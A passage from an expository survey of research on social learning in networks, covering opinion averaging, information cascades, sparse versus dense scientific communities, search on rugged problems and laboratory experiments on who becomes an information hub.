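Suppose links run both ways and everyone divides their attention equally among the people they listen to. If farmer i listens to d_i people, counting themselves, and D is the sum of these numbers over the whole village, then farmer i's influence is s_i = d_i/D. We can check this by adding up the influence farmer i gets from each listener. A listener j has influence d_j/D and gives farmer i a share 1/d_j of it, which is 1/D. Farmer i has d_i listeners, counting themselves, so the total is d_i/D.

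In a star with n leaves, the hub listens to n + 1 people and each leaf to two, so D is 3n + 1. The hub's influence is

(n + 1) / (3n + 1),

which is 0.375 with five leaves and 0.336 with a hundred. It approaches one third, however many leaves there are.

Suppose pineapple needs 100 kilograms of fertilizer and there are very many leaves, whose estimates average 100. Ama, the hub, starts at 130. In the first round she hears everyone and moves to about 100, but each leaf averages its own estimate with hers, so the leaves' average rises to 115. In the second round their average pulls her back up to about 115, while theirs falls to 107.5. The estimates swing back and forth and settle at 110. Ama's error of 30 has become an error of 10 for the whole village, because she doesn't recognise her own mistake when the leaves repeat it to her.

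If initial estimates have a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 kilograms, a simple average of 1,001 farmers' estimates would have a typical error of about 0.3 kilograms. Farmers in the star with 1,000 leaves settle on an estimate with a typical error of about 3.3 kilograms.

### When a crowd is wise

Golub and Jackson call a growing society wise if its final estimate comes arbitrarily close to the truth as the number of people increases. They prove that this happens if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks to zero. If one person's influence stays above some fixed positive level, as the hub's does in a star network, that person's error never averages out.

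When links run both ways and people divide their attention equally, a crowd fails to be wise only if somebody keeps a fixed share of all the links as the group grows. Unequal numbers of contacts alone do not cause failure. In the unequal village, where 90 per cent of farmers have two contacts and 10 per cent have 22, each hub has an influence of 0.46 per cent if there are 1,000 farmers, and less if there are more. But the inequality still wastes information. With 1,000 farmers, the village's final estimate is only about as accurate as a simple average of 410 farmers' estimates.

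When people divide their attention unequally, the number of listeners someone has can be a misleading guide to their influence. Suppose everyone else gives a leader a share *a* of their attention and the rest to their own opinion, while the leader gives the others a share *b* in total. By Golub and Jackson's formula, the leader's influence is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* and *b* are both 1 per cent, the leader has half of all the influence, even though the others almost ignore the leader. If *a* is 1 per cent and *b* is 99 per cent, the leader's influence is 1 per cent.

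The star fits the same formula, with a equal to one half and b close to 1. If the hub gave the leaves only 10 per cent of its attention, its influence would rise from one third to 83 per cent. *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation* (2025) models people who change their influence in this way, by adjusting the weight they give their own opinion.

A person can dominate a large group even if only one other person listens to them directly. Suppose farmers stand in a long line, and each gives three quarters of their attention to the farmer in front and a quarter to the one behind. The first farmer, with nobody in front, gives the three quarters to their own opinion. Each farmer then has a third of the influence of the one in front, so the first farmer has two thirds of all the influence.

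Golub and Jackson show that a crowd is wise if no small group receives unlimited attention relative to what it gives to others, and no small group ignores almost everyone else. The star breaks the first condition and the line breaks the second.

These results assume that everyone starts with an estimate. In *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016), some people start without one, and an initial estimate counts roughly in proportion to the number of people it reaches before any other, with better connected people counting for more. For example, in a ring of 100 farmers, only farmers 1, 11, 21, 31 and 41 might start with an estimate. Farmers 1 and 41 are the closest to the uninformed farmers from 42 to 100, so their estimates count for about 35 per cent each, and the other three for about 10 per cent each. A network that is wise when everyone has an opinion may therefore fail when few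 people do.

### People who allow for repetition

DeGroot learners go wrong in the star because they don't notice when they are hearing the same information twice. Bayesian learners, who know the network and reason correctly about it, would correct for this, but they can still go wrong if they see other people's choices and not the information behind them.

Bikhchandani and colleagues explain the best known failure of this kind, the information cascade. Ann, Bob and Carol decide one after another whether to adopt a new crop. Suppose each has a private signal, evidence that only they can see, that is right 70 per cent of the time. Ann follows her signal. Bob does the same if his signal agrees with Ann's choice, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If Ann and Bob both adopt, Carol adopts too, even if her own signal is bad, because the evidence from their two choices outweighs it. Her choice therefore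 reveals nothing about her signal, so everyone after her is in the same position. About 25 per cent of groups settle permanently on the wrong choice, no matter how many people join.

In *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*, Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues (2011) let each person see only some of the earlier choices. They call a finite group excessively influential if infinitely many later people have a real chance of seeing nobody outside it. For example, if everyone sees only the first ten people, later people can never know much more than those ten did. They prove that learning always fails when such a group exists. If there is none and private signals can be arbitrarily strong, everyone who comes late enough is almost certain to choose correctly.

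A royal family is not excessively influential if people also see someone who decided recently. A person can always do at least as well as someone they see by copying them, and slightly better by going against that choice when their own signal points strongly the other way. These small improvements add up from one person to the next, as long as people can see recent choices. People who watch the royals may learn more slowly, but they know everybody else is watching the royals too and allow for it.

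Acemoglu and colleagues also give an example of how recent the choices must be. Suppose the nth person sees each of the n − 1 people before them with probability 3/(n − 1). Everyone then sees three people on average, but in the long run about 5 per cent see nobody, so learning fails. If the probability falls any more slowly, such as in proportion to 1/√(n − 1), learning succeeds.

If private signals have a maximum strength, learning fails in most networks, including those in which everyone sees all earlier choices. But it can succeed if a few people decide without seeing anyone. Suppose the nth person has a 1/n chance of seeing nobody and otherwise sees everyone before them. Only about 14 of the first million people then decide alone. When everyone else is following the crowd, only these people might go against it, so any contrary choice reveals a private signal. This is enough for the group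 to learn the truth eventually, but it could take a very long time because so few people decide alone.

### When people choose again and again

Mossel and colleagues model agents who each get one signal and then choose repeatedly. Their egalitarian condition requires that nobody watch more than d others and that, if Ama watches Kofi, Kofi can learn about Ama through a chain of at most L links.

To see why this leads to the truth, suppose infinitely many people live on a square grid and each watches four neighbours. Mossel and colleagues prove that they all end up making the same choice. But by any given date, two people who are far enough apart have received no information in common. If they still almost always agree, their choices cannot depend on the luck of their own signals, and only the truth can explain the agreement.

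A royal family can break the second part of the condition, because the royals hardly see the public. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) show in a supplement that learning can fail in such a network if signals have a maximum strength. The royals' first choices are so much more informative than any one person's signal that the public ignore their own signals afterwards. If each of five royals has a 30 per cent chance of being misled, all five are wrong 0.24 per cent of the time, and the rest of society then follows them, however large it is.

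This seems to contradict Acemoglu and colleagues, who find royal families harmless. But in their model people arrive one at a time with new signals, and some people's signals are strong enough that they go against the royals. Here all the signals arrive at the start, and everyone discards theirs at the same time.

In the second example, the "mad king", the people see only the king, who watches far more others than the first part of the condition allows. He also learns from a small court and from a regent, who hears from a large bureaucracy. If any of the people act on their own signals, the king will stop making choices that reveal what he has learned. To keep learning from him, they all make the same choice regardless of their signals, and the information in those signals is lost.

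If the people cared little about the future, they would act on their signals at first, and the group would very probably learn the truth. Patient people can therefore learn less than impatient ones. Mossel and colleagues could not establish whether the king would want to carry out his threat, so this example is weaker than the first.

### Taking every choice at face value

In *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2017), people again decide in turn, but they believe that everyone before them acted only on private information. Each person's choice shows exactly how confident they are. In a complete network, the second person combines their own signal with the first person's. The third adds both earlier choices to their own signal and so counts the first signal twice. The fourth counts it four times, the fifth eight times, and so on. In the long run, the first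 signal has half the total weight, the second a quarter and the third an eighth.

A weaker link reduces this repetition. If everyone gives each earlier choice only a fraction q of full weight, the probability that the group becomes certain of the wrong answer is

Φ(−√((q + 2)/q) / σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and σ measures how noisy the signals are. With σ = 2, someone relying only on their own signal is wrong 31 per cent of the time. The group goes wrong about 19 per cent of the time if q is 1, 17 per cent if it is 0.75 and 7 per cent if it is 0.25. Dasaratha and He also found sparse networks more accurate in a laboratory experiment.

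Extra links are so harmful here because people decide in order, which makes the early ones influential. Many later people see the first few, who see hardly anyone. DeGroot learners can correct each other over many rounds, and in a large network where nobody has too much influence, they reach the truth at any density. Dasaratha and He's naive learners each decide once, and they are guaranteed to learn the truth only if every person's influence is negligible, which almost none of the usual network models allow.

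### Homophily

People tend to have links to others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. In *How Homophily Affects Learning and Diffusion in Networks* (Golub and Jackson, 2008), the effect of homophily depends on whether people average opinions or pass on news.

Suppose two equally large groups of farmers disagree about fertilizer. One group's estimates average 80 kilograms and the other's 120. Each farmer has nine contacts in their own group and one in the other, and in every round adopts the simple average of those contacts' estimates. The gap between the groups shrinks by 20 per cent per round, because nine tenths of what a farmer hears comes from people in the same group. It takes 17 rounds to reduce the gap from 40 kilograms to less than 1. If every farmer had eighteen contacts inside the group and two outside, it would take just as long, since the proportions are the same.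 With six inside and four outside, it would take only three rounds.

By contrast, news that travels by the shortest path spreads faster when people have more contacts. With ten contacts each, the number of people it can reach grows roughly tenfold with each step, so it takes about four steps to cross a population of 10,000. With twenty contacts each, it takes about three. Having most links inside one group changes who hears first but hardly affects the average distance between two people, because one outside contact each is enough to carry the news to other groups early on.

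Golub and Jackson infer from this that if technology makes it easier to find similar people, and people use it to add contacts mainly within their own group, news will travel faster but the groups will take longer to agree. They found a good fit between the predictions and friendship networks in more than eighty high schools.

A group that agrees quickly isn't more likely to be right. If everyone listens only to one person, they agree at once but share that person's error. If everyone listens mostly to themselves and divides the rest of their attention equally among the others, the crowd is wise but may take arbitrarily long to agree. Among Dasaratha and He's naive learners, slower agreement even helps. Two segregated groups are less likely than two well-mixed ones to end up certain of the wrong answer, because more independent signals enter the discussion before opinions settle. But segregated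 groups may disagree forever if people see only which option others chose and not how confident they were.

### The same links can help or harm

People's rationality only partly explains the disagreement over density. In *Information Aggregation and Social Networks*, Noguchi, Sato and colleagues (2026) study which network gives the last person the best chance of being right when Bayesian learners decide in turn. In the best network, the last person sees everyone who decided earlier. The paper proves that any pattern of links among those earlier people is the single best one for some combination of signals and initial beliefs.

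In their simplest example, three people each get a signal that is right 90 per cent of the time, and anyone who is undecided keeps the old crop. If the first two decide separately, the third can infer both signals from their choices and is right 97.2 per cent of the time. If the second sees the first's choice, this falls to 93.6 per cent. When the first person keeps the old crop, the second does too, whatever their own signal, so the third learns nothing from the second choice. The better arrangement is a star whose hub listens and decides last, whereas the hub in the DeGroot star also influences the people it listens to.

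If some signals are much stronger than others, the complete network can be best. Suppose ten people in a row adopt a crop and the eleventh refuses. Anyone who knows that the eleventh saw the other ten choices can tell that this person had very strong evidence. If all eleven had decided separately, the refusal would look like any other. Noguchi and colleagues consider groups in which the first few people decide separately and everyone after them sees all earlier choices. As conclusive signals become more common, or ordinary ones less accurate, fewer people should decide separately.

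Which network feature matters most for reaching the truth depends on what people can observe and how they reason. When DeGroot learners divide their attention equally among their neighbours, each person's influence is proportional to their number of neighbours. In *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018), where people keep estimating something that changes over time, influence depends much more on the quality of a person's own signal than on their number of neighbours. People with very many neighbours learn almost as well as possible only if those neighbours have sufficiently different kinds of signal. If everyone has the same kind of signal, learning falls short of this in every network.

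## Many possible solutions: keeping different approaches alive

In most of the models so far, people judge one new option. A village learning to grow pineapple has far more, because planting dates, spacing and fertilizers combine in hundreds of ways. Nobody can try them all, so the village depends on its farmers trying different things. If everyone hears at once which method has done best so far, they may all copy it and leave a better one untried. Slower communication can help, because it gives farmers who are trying something else more time to find out how good it is.

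People can give up a good option even when there are only two, if they learn about an option only while somebody is using it. This happens to Bala and Goyal's farmers when the royal family has a bad season and the whole line gives up a good crop.

### Four researchers and a new treatment

Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) applies Bala and Goyal's model to scientists. In his example, four medical researchers can use an old treatment they understand well or a new one that may be better or worse. Ann puts the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, Bob at 0.49, Carol at 0.51 and Dana at 0.66. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only Carol and Dana try the new one. Like Bala and Goyal's farmers, they never try anything just to learn about it.

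The new treatment is better, but an experiment with it still gives a discouraging result with probability 0.4, compared with 0.6 if it were worse. The probability that both Carol and Dana get discouraging results is 0.16. If all four researchers see both results, their beliefs fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody then thinks the new treatment is better, so nobody tests it again. They learn nothing about it from working on the old treatment, so they never discover their mistake. If Dana had seen only her own result, her belief would have been 0.56 and she would have kept testing the new treatment.

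Suppose they continue for a second round, with experiments that are just as informative as the first. The chance that they have all given up the better treatment by then depends on who sees whose results:

| Who sees whom | Links | Chance of giving up the better treatment within two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees everyone | 6 | 25% |
| Star with Dana in the middle | 3 | 21% |
| Ring in which Carol and Dana are not neighbours | 4 | 7% |
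| Star with Ann in the middle | 3 | 6% |

The two stars have the same pattern of links but very different outcomes. With Dana in the middle, she is the most hopeful researcher, but she hears everybody's bad news and everybody hears hers. With Ann in the middle, Carol and Dana do not see each other's results, so one of them can be unlucky without discouraging the other. Ann hears about both failures, but she was not going to test the treatment anyway.

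Medicine may have lost decades by abandoning a correct idea too early. In the first half of the twentieth century, some researchers thought that bacteria caused stomach ulcers and others blamed acid. In 1954 a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up on the bacterial explanation. The study had used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly. Robin Warren saw them in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that they are the main cause of ulcers. A few doctors had kept treating ulcers with antibiotics and reported success, but nobody can know whether the idea would have recovered sooner if fewer people had read the 1954 study.

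### The ring, the wheel and the complete network

Zollman also simulated groups of three to ten researchers connected in a ring, a complete network or a wheel, which is a ring in which one member is also linked to everyone else.

In the simulations, the new treatment is always better, and researchers start with random beliefs. A run ends when everyone has gone back to the old treatment, or when everyone is more than 99.99 per cent sure that the new one is better. In 10,000 runs for each network and group size, researchers in the ring found the truth most often, followed by those in the wheel and then those in the complete network. The complete network was the fastest and the ring the slowest.

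The wheel might do worse than the ring because it has more links or because one member has far more links than the others. To separate these explanations, Zollman simulated every possible network of up to six people. Among the six-person networks, density was the best predictor of success, and denser networks succeeded less often. Clustering was the only other measure that improved the prediction, and it also made success less likely. Variance in the number of links per person was not correlated with success. The wheel's extra links, rather than its inequality, therefore seem to cause the harm.

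The table of four researchers suggests why inequality might make no difference on average. A hub can help or harm depending on who it is, and Zollman gave everyone random beliefs, so the effects of helpful and harmful hubs could cancel out. The six people in these simulations also cannot differ much in how many contacts they have, whereas in a group of thousands, a hub could have thousands of contacts while most people have two.

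Sparse networks succeed more often because an unlucky result reaches fewer people. When the new treatment gave disappointing results, about four times as many people changed what they were doing in a highly connected network as in a sparse one. When only one researcher was still testing it, the highly connected group was almost three times as likely to stop testing it in the next round. Good results also reach fewer people in a sparse network, so they spread more slowly. The six-person networks all succeeded about 80 to 90 per cent of the time, but the slowest took several times as long as the fastest.

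### Only when the problem is hard

In these simulations, the old treatment works 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent, and each researcher treats 1,000 patients per round. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with other values, at least 10,000 times for each setting, and found that the ring's advantage soon disappears.

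With ten researchers, the gap between the ring and the complete network is below 2 percentage points when the new treatment works 51 per cent of the time, and there is no gap from 52.5 per cent upwards. The gap widens if researchers treat fewer patients per round and shrinks as the group grows. With 100 researchers and the original 50.1 per cent, those in the ring find the truth in every run, and those in the complete network find it in 99.12 per cent of runs. This takes an average of 1,977 rounds in the ring and 20 in the complete network.

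These results depend on how often chance makes the better treatment look worse. A batch of 1,000 patients counts against the new treatment if fewer than 500 recover. When the true recovery rate is 50.1 per cent, this happens in about 46 per cent of batches, so a batch is hardly more informative than a coin toss. At 51 per cent it happens in about 25 per cent of batches, and at 52.5 per cent in only 5 per cent. When misleading batches are this rare, researchers seldom get enough of them at once to mislead the group, so a sparse network has little misleading evidence to keep from spreading.

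Someone who starts undecided needs roughly 1,150 batches with a 50.1 per cent success rate to become 99.99 per cent sure. A hundred researchers who all test the treatment and see each other's results could collect these in 12 rounds. Someone in a ring sees three batches per round and would need almost 400 rounds, even if both neighbours tested the treatment from the start. Testing can also take many rounds to spread around the ring.

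Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that fewer links help only if the options are nearly equal, the group is small and each round brings little data. It is odd to advise people with too little evidence to share less of it, and they point out other remedies. Researchers could demand more data before dropping a theory, or some could keep testing the less promising one. Rosenstock and colleagues still think the effect is possible in real science, but they are less confident that it happens regularly, because nobody knows which research communities resemble which model.

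In Zollman's 2010 version of the model, as Rosenstock and colleagues describe it, researchers consider every possible success rate, and sparse networks again do better. Strong initial opinions also keep researchers from giving up too early. But combining sparse networks with strong opinions can make disagreement last too long, because stubborn people who hear little from others may still disagree after 10,000 rounds.

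The benefit of sparse links also depends on how often people explore on purpose. In a 2016 model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, groups of eight choose between an option that always pays 0 and a risky one that pays 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 9. Everyone picks whichever has done better so far but tries the other with a fixed probability. When Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model, the ring earned more at a probability of 5 per cent, and the complete network earned more at 35 per cent. Continued exploration protects a group from early mistakes without slow communication, so the group benefits from faster news. Both differences shrank when the risky option was more clearly better.

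### Rugged problems

Most practical problems have far more solutions than anyone can try, and the parts of a solution depend on each other. Suppose a farmer can plant early or late, and space the plants widely or closely. Early planting yields 6 with wide spacing and 5 with close spacing, while late planting yields 4 with wide spacing and 8 with close spacing. A farmer who starts with early planting and wide spacing and changes one thing at a time will find that either change lowers the yield, and so will never reach the best method.

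Researchers picture such a problem as a landscape in which each point is a solution and its height is the payoff. People climb by making small improvements until no single change helps. Everybody eventually reaches the top if there is only one peak, but on a rugged landscape with many peaks, people get stuck on low ones. Copying somebody on a higher peak helps the copier, but it also brings the group closer to all being on the same peak.

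Lazer and Friedman (2007) simulated groups searching rugged landscapes in which agents copied the best solution among their contacts. In the long run, groups whose members saw only their nearest neighbours found better solutions than groups in which everyone saw everyone. Mason and Watts (2012) found the opposite in an experiment with people. Participants in groups of 16 each saw the solutions of three others, in one of eight networks that differed in how quickly information could cross them. They called the fast networks "unambiguously better".

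### How people copy

Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, suspected that the two studies disagreed because simulated agents and real people copy in different ways. In their simulations, 100 agents search among 32,768 possible solutions, each made up of 15 yes-or-no choices. Each choice contributes to the payoff independently in the simple version, while in the complex version its contribution depends on several other choices. Payoffs fall steeply as solutions get worse, so a solution 90 per cent as good as the best one earns only 43 per cent as much.

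In each of 200 rounds, an agent looks at the solutions of three contacts, or nine in some simulations. The agent considers the best of these solutions under the first rule and the most common one under the second, called conformity. Under either rule, the agent adopts that solution only if it beats their own. Otherwise the agent changes one of their own 15 choices at random and keeps the change if it improves their solution.

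Barkoczi and Galesic compared ten networks, averaging over 1,000 runs, and found that which network works better depends on the rule agents use to learn from each other. When agents copied the best, groups did better in networks where information had further to travel. The correlation between the group's average payoff and the longest distance between any two members was 0.83. When agents conformed, it was −0.77, so groups did better where information spread faster. With three contacts sampled, conformity beat copying the best in every network on the complex problem. On the simple problem, both rules led everyone to the best solution, but copying the best got them there sooner.

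Conformity works well because it delays copying. If the three solutions an agent sees are all different, none is the most common, so the agent searches alone. At the start, with 32,768 possibilities, the chance that any two match is about 1 in 10,000. Almost every agent therefore explores at first, and copying takes over only once several agents have independently reached or adopted the same solution. Agents who copy the best start copying in the first round, and the whole group soon has a single solution. They therefore benefit from a slow network, which delays the spread of solutions, while conformists benefit from a fast one.

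Looking at fewer contacts had a similar effect. Agents who sampled three did better on the complex problem than those who sampled nine, whichever rule they used, because they were less likely to find a solution worth copying early.

The explanation for the experimental results is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Mason and Watts's participants were disproportionately likely to copy a solution if two or three of their contacts had it, which resembles conformity, but Barkoczi and Galesic do not know exactly what rules the participants followed. Each simulated group used only one rule, whereas real groups probably mix them. In both studies, everyone in a sparse network had the same number of contacts, so neither shows how hubs affect the search.

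### Copying or collaborating

In *Copy or collaborate?*, Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) offer a second explanation. In most of these models, people use their contacts only to copy finished solutions, so a group can find only what its members could have found separately. Real colleagues also help each other improve what they already have.

In their simulation, 16 agents move across a grid in search of higher payoffs. Each agent and each cell has one of 100 skills. An agent can see the payoffs of adjacent cells, and of cells within a distance of six that match its own skill. With probability p, an agent collaborates and can also see nearby cells that match its contacts' skills. Otherwise it copies its best-performing contact, if that contact's payoff is higher than that of any cell the agent can see.

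There are 104 cells within this distance besides the agent's own and the adjacent ones, and about one in a hundred matches a given skill. An agent working alone therefore sees about ten cells, including the current one. Collaborating raises this to about 12 with two neighbours in a line, and to about 24 with everybody in a complete network. Extra contacts give collaborators more places to go, but they give agents who only copy more reason to go where others have gone.

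The line of 16 agents did better than the complete network when agents only copied, but the complete network did better when they only collaborated, both in the group's best solution and in the average one. On a rugged landscape, the best solution found by fully connected agents who only copied was worse than the best found by the same number of agents who never communicated. But copying raised the average payoff, because it brought everyone up to the leader's level.

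Whether the best solution or the average matters more depends on the task. An engineering team needs one good design, so its best solution matters more, but in a village where each farmer lives off their own field, the average matters more. In groups that collaborated more, the best member did better and the worst member did worse. In a well-connected group, collaborating first and copying later combined the advantages of both.

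Finding information and interpreting it may also require different network structures. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, gave people in 16-person networks a complex problem that required them to find information and then work out what it meant. In clustered networks, people gathered more diverse information but came up with less diverse theories. So a group could need more clustering at the start of an investigation than at the end.

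### Where the evidence stands

Zollman's 2025 survey, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, finds in both models and experiments that groups do better on difficult problems if their members try different things for a while. Such diversity hardly matters for easy problems, since most people would solve them on their own. The survey lists several ways to keep a group diverse, including fewer links, strong opinions, ignoring some subgroups and confirmation bias. Nearly all of them delay agreement, and some make a community more likely to split into opposing camps.

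The survey cites Mason and Watts among the experiments in which limiting information sometimes improved a group's performance. But Barkoczi and Galesic, and Akçakır and colleagues, report that Mason and Watts found fast networks better, so this experiment is weak support for the idea. An earlier experiment by Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) gives stronger support. Rosenstock and colleagues report that its less connected groups seemed to do better when the search was more difficult. The evidence is therefore stronger for diversity itself than for any particular network as a way to maintain it.

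Diversity can also help later if the best solution changes. Suppose new pests or prices reshuffle the payoffs, so that a method's old yield no longer predicts its new one. The best of m randomly ranked methods beats, on average, a share m/(m + 1) of all methods. If the whole village uses one method, that method will therefore rank in the middle on average after the change. If the village uses five, the best of them will on average beat 83 per cent of all methods, and the other farmers can copy it. With ten, the best will on average beat 91 per cent. The links between farmers who use different methods must be strong enough for them to learn which method is now best, but weak enough that they have not all adopted the same method before the change. Barkoczi and Galesic repeated their comparison of copying rules in changing environments and found the same pattern.

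### Combining two lines of work

In the landscape models, a group needs only one member to reach the highest peak. But some inventions combine several earlier ones, so a group has to pursue more than one line of work to have all the parts.

Derex and Boyd (2016) tested this with people playing a computer game. Players started with six ingredients and mixed them three at a time to make potions, which they could then use as ingredients. There were two paths of increasingly valuable potions, and players could make the most valuable potion only by combining the final potions from both. In some groups, everyone saw all the discoveries after each round. In others, people worked in pairs and changed partners after several rounds. Only the groups that worked in pairs completed both paths and combined them.

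In *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality*, Moser and Smaldino (2023) simulated the game. Agents choose ingredients in proportion to their value, so they tend to stay on whichever path they start on. The three starting ingredients on each path are worth 24 in total, so at first an agent is equally likely to pick from either. The first potion on a path is worth 48 and the second 109. Once an agent has the first potion from path A, the chance of picking an ingredient from path B falls from 50 to 25 per cent, and with the second potion it falls to 12 per cent. In a fully connected group, everybody gets the same potions at the same time, so the whole group tends to neglect the same path.

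In random networks of 10 to 100 agents, groups with fewer links combined the two paths sooner, and so did groups whose members passed on only some of their discoveries. In networks of tightly linked cliques with a few links between them, many small cliques did better than a few large ones. Larger groups needed fewer rounds to combine the paths, but about the same number of attempts in total. Swapping contacts at random did not help agents in random networks, and it slowed down those in small cliques because it mixed cliques that had been working on different paths.

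The game is unusually well suited to producing this result because it has exactly two paths, both essential, and agents never forget a potion or lose anything by trying a mixture. A group that needs only one good method of growing pineapple has less reason to keep its farmers apart.

### Who benefits

In Moser and Smaldino's simulations, everything that sped up the final discovery also made agents more unequal at the time of that discovery. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all agents hold equally good potions and rises towards 1 as fewer agents hold the best ones. Speed and inequality go together because a group working on two paths at once necessarily has members who are ahead on one and behind on the other.

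They also simulated the game on real social networks of people and animals, 1,000 times on each network. The simulations took only the pattern of links from the real networks, and none of the people or animals played the game.

| Network | Members | Average distance between two members | Rounds to the final discovery | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baboons | 25 | 1.73 | 514 | 0.121 |
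| Chimpanzees | 23 | 1.71 | 509 | 0.132 |
| Karate club | 34 | 2.42 | 192 | 0.176 |
| Coastal hunter-gatherers | 37 | 1.32 | 375 | 0.153 |
| Forest hunter-gatherers | 53 | 2.03 | 145 | 0.153 |
| University department | 51 | 3.64 | 43 | 0.265 |

The department and the forest hunter-gatherers are about the same size, but the department needed 70 per cent fewer rounds and ended up much more unequal. The karate club was also faster than the coastal hunter-gatherers, a network of similar size. In both pairs, members are further apart in the faster network.

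These unequal outcomes do not require unequal numbers of contacts. An agent in a ring can be far ahead of the others even though everyone has two links. The comparison of real networks cannot isolate the effect of hubs, because the networks also differ in size, density and distance. Moser and Smaldino cite another simulation of the same game in which core-periphery networks with sparse links between communities did better than denser networks divided into modules, so having a core does not rule out innovation.

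In random networks of 100 agents, those who made the final combination tended to have more contacts and to lie on more of the shortest paths between other agents. The agents who first completed either innovation path were only slightly more central than average. All agents in the model are equally capable, so some looked like geniuses only because the parts of the invention reached them first. Their lead was temporary, since everyone in a connected network eventually receives every potion.

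In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's core-periphery networks, well-connected agents make fewer of the discoveries because they can wait for others' results. Agents in the potions game never choose to wait, so extra contacts only bring them more ingredients. Whether well-connected agents contribute more or less than others therefore depends partly on whether they can benefit from a finding without working on it.

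Employees of a single firm fit the second pattern better than the first. *Innovator Networks Within the Firm and the Quality of Innovation* covers more than 28,000 people who proposed ideas through the firm's suggestion system. Those with more contacts proposed better ideas. Among people with the same number of contacts, those who linked otherwise separate groups had worse ideas in the short run but better ones in the medium run. Their colleagues also had better ideas, and this effect lasted. Network size made no difference once the study controlled for contacts and for links between separate groups.

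These findings are observational, so they do not prove that contacts improve ideas. Colleagues may seek out people who already have good ones. The findings are also consistent with the simulations in which sparse groups do better, because a person can gain from having more contacts than others even if the group would lose if everyone had more. The benefit to colleagues suggests that links between separate groups are the most valuable to others. People who care only about their own ideas may form too few of these links, especially as the links seem to make those ideas worse at first.

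## What happens in laboratories and villages

The study of the firm's suggestion system could not separate the effect of having many contacts from the effect of being someone others like to talk to. In a laboratory, researchers can decide who sees whom, or let people choose their links under the same rules as in a model. The stakes are more real in the field, but researchers there may not know what the network looks like (Chandrasekhar and Jackson, 2025, *Experimenting with Networks*).

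### Four people choosing links and effort

Much of the laboratory evidence on who produces information comes from tests of Galeotti and Goyal's model, in which a few hubs produce all the information and everyone else pays to link to them. In *Information Acquisition and Exchange in Social Networks* (2015), Goyal, Rosenkranz and colleagues put 152 people in Utrecht into groups of four, with new groups every round. Each person could buy information for 5 points a unit and link to others for 10, 24 or 36 points a link. Someone with access to y units, counting their own and their direct contacts', earned y(29 − y) before costs.

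A person alone would buy 12 units. In theory, a group would also buy 12 in total, whatever a link costs. If one hub buys all 12 and links cost 36, the hub earns 144 points and the others earn 168 each.

Everyone could see the others' links, purchases and earnings, and could change their own choices at any time. Each round lasted at least 105 seconds and then stopped at a random moment in the next half minute. Earnings depended only on the choices in place at that moment.

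| Points per link | Average units bought by the group | Predicted units | Links, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.2 | 12 | 5 |
| 24 | 17.6 | 12 | 4 |
| 36 | 19.5 | 12 | 3 |

Groups bought more than the theory predicts but far less than the 48 units that four unconnected people would buy. The typical person had access to almost exactly 12 units at every link price. When links were expensive, people formed fewer of them, so each unit reached fewer people and the group needed more units to keep everyone at 12.

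People with more incoming links bought more information, so hubs were investing rather than free riding. But Goyal and colleagues think hubs also tried to get away with buying less. Suppose a link costs 36 points and the hub cuts its purchases from 12 units to 9. The other three still gain by linking to the hub, because buying 9 units themselves would cost 45 points. Each then buys 3 units to get back to 12, so the group has 18 units and the hub has access to all of them. If the hub bought fewer than 7.2 units, the others would do better to drop their links.

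The median group of four earned less than it would have in equilibrium. When a link cost 10 points, it earned 680 points in total, while any equilibrium gives at least 696. When a link cost 36 points, it earned 611, compared with 648 in equilibrium. Only about a quarter of groups formed a network of the shape the theory predicts.

Goyal and colleagues also let one group member buy information at 3 points a unit instead of 5. The theory predicts that this person will always be the only hub. Their odds of becoming the hub were more than five times as high as anyone else's, but groups formed about as many links as before. A small advantage therefore helps decide who becomes the hub, but much less reliably than the theory predicts.

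### Hubs in groups of up to a hundred

Four people can easily keep track of each other. In *Network Formation in Large Groups*, Choi, Goyal and Moisan (2019) ran a similar game with 1,096 people in groups of 4, 8, 50 and 100. Each unit of effort cost 11 points and each link cost 95. People got the full benefit of their contacts' effort and half the benefit of their contacts' contacts' effort. A person alone would choose 9 units, and nobody could choose more than 20.

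In one equilibrium, the hub produces 9 units and everyone else links to it and produces nothing. The hub earns 81 points and the others earn 85 each. Large groups also have an approximate equilibrium in which the hub produces nothing, 18 others produce one unit each, and the hub passes their information on. The hub earns about 200 points, the active members 79 each and the rest 85 each. Choi and colleagues call the first kind of hub an influencer and the second a connector.

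Each round lasted six minutes, and payment was based on one randomly chosen second from the last five minutes. At first, people saw everyone's effort but only their own earnings.

Links became very unequal, especially in larger groups. The Gini coefficient of incoming links rose from 0.61 in groups of four to 0.89 in groups of a hundred, where 97 per cent of people never had the most links. In one group of a hundred, a player labelled P26 became the hub in the first minute by choosing the maximum effort of 20. By the third minute P26 had cut its effort substantially, while another player, P97, stayed at 20. By the fifth minute most of P26's followers had moved to P97.

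This kind of rivalry was common in large groups but not in small ones:

| | Groups of 4 or 8 | Groups of 50 or 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of the most connected person | 8.8 | 15.1 |
| Effort of the second most connected | 5.2 | 13.2 |
| Average effort of the others | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Median earnings of the most connected | 86.5 | 59 |
| Median earnings of the second most connected | 81 | 47 |
| Median earnings of the others | 85 | 126.5 |

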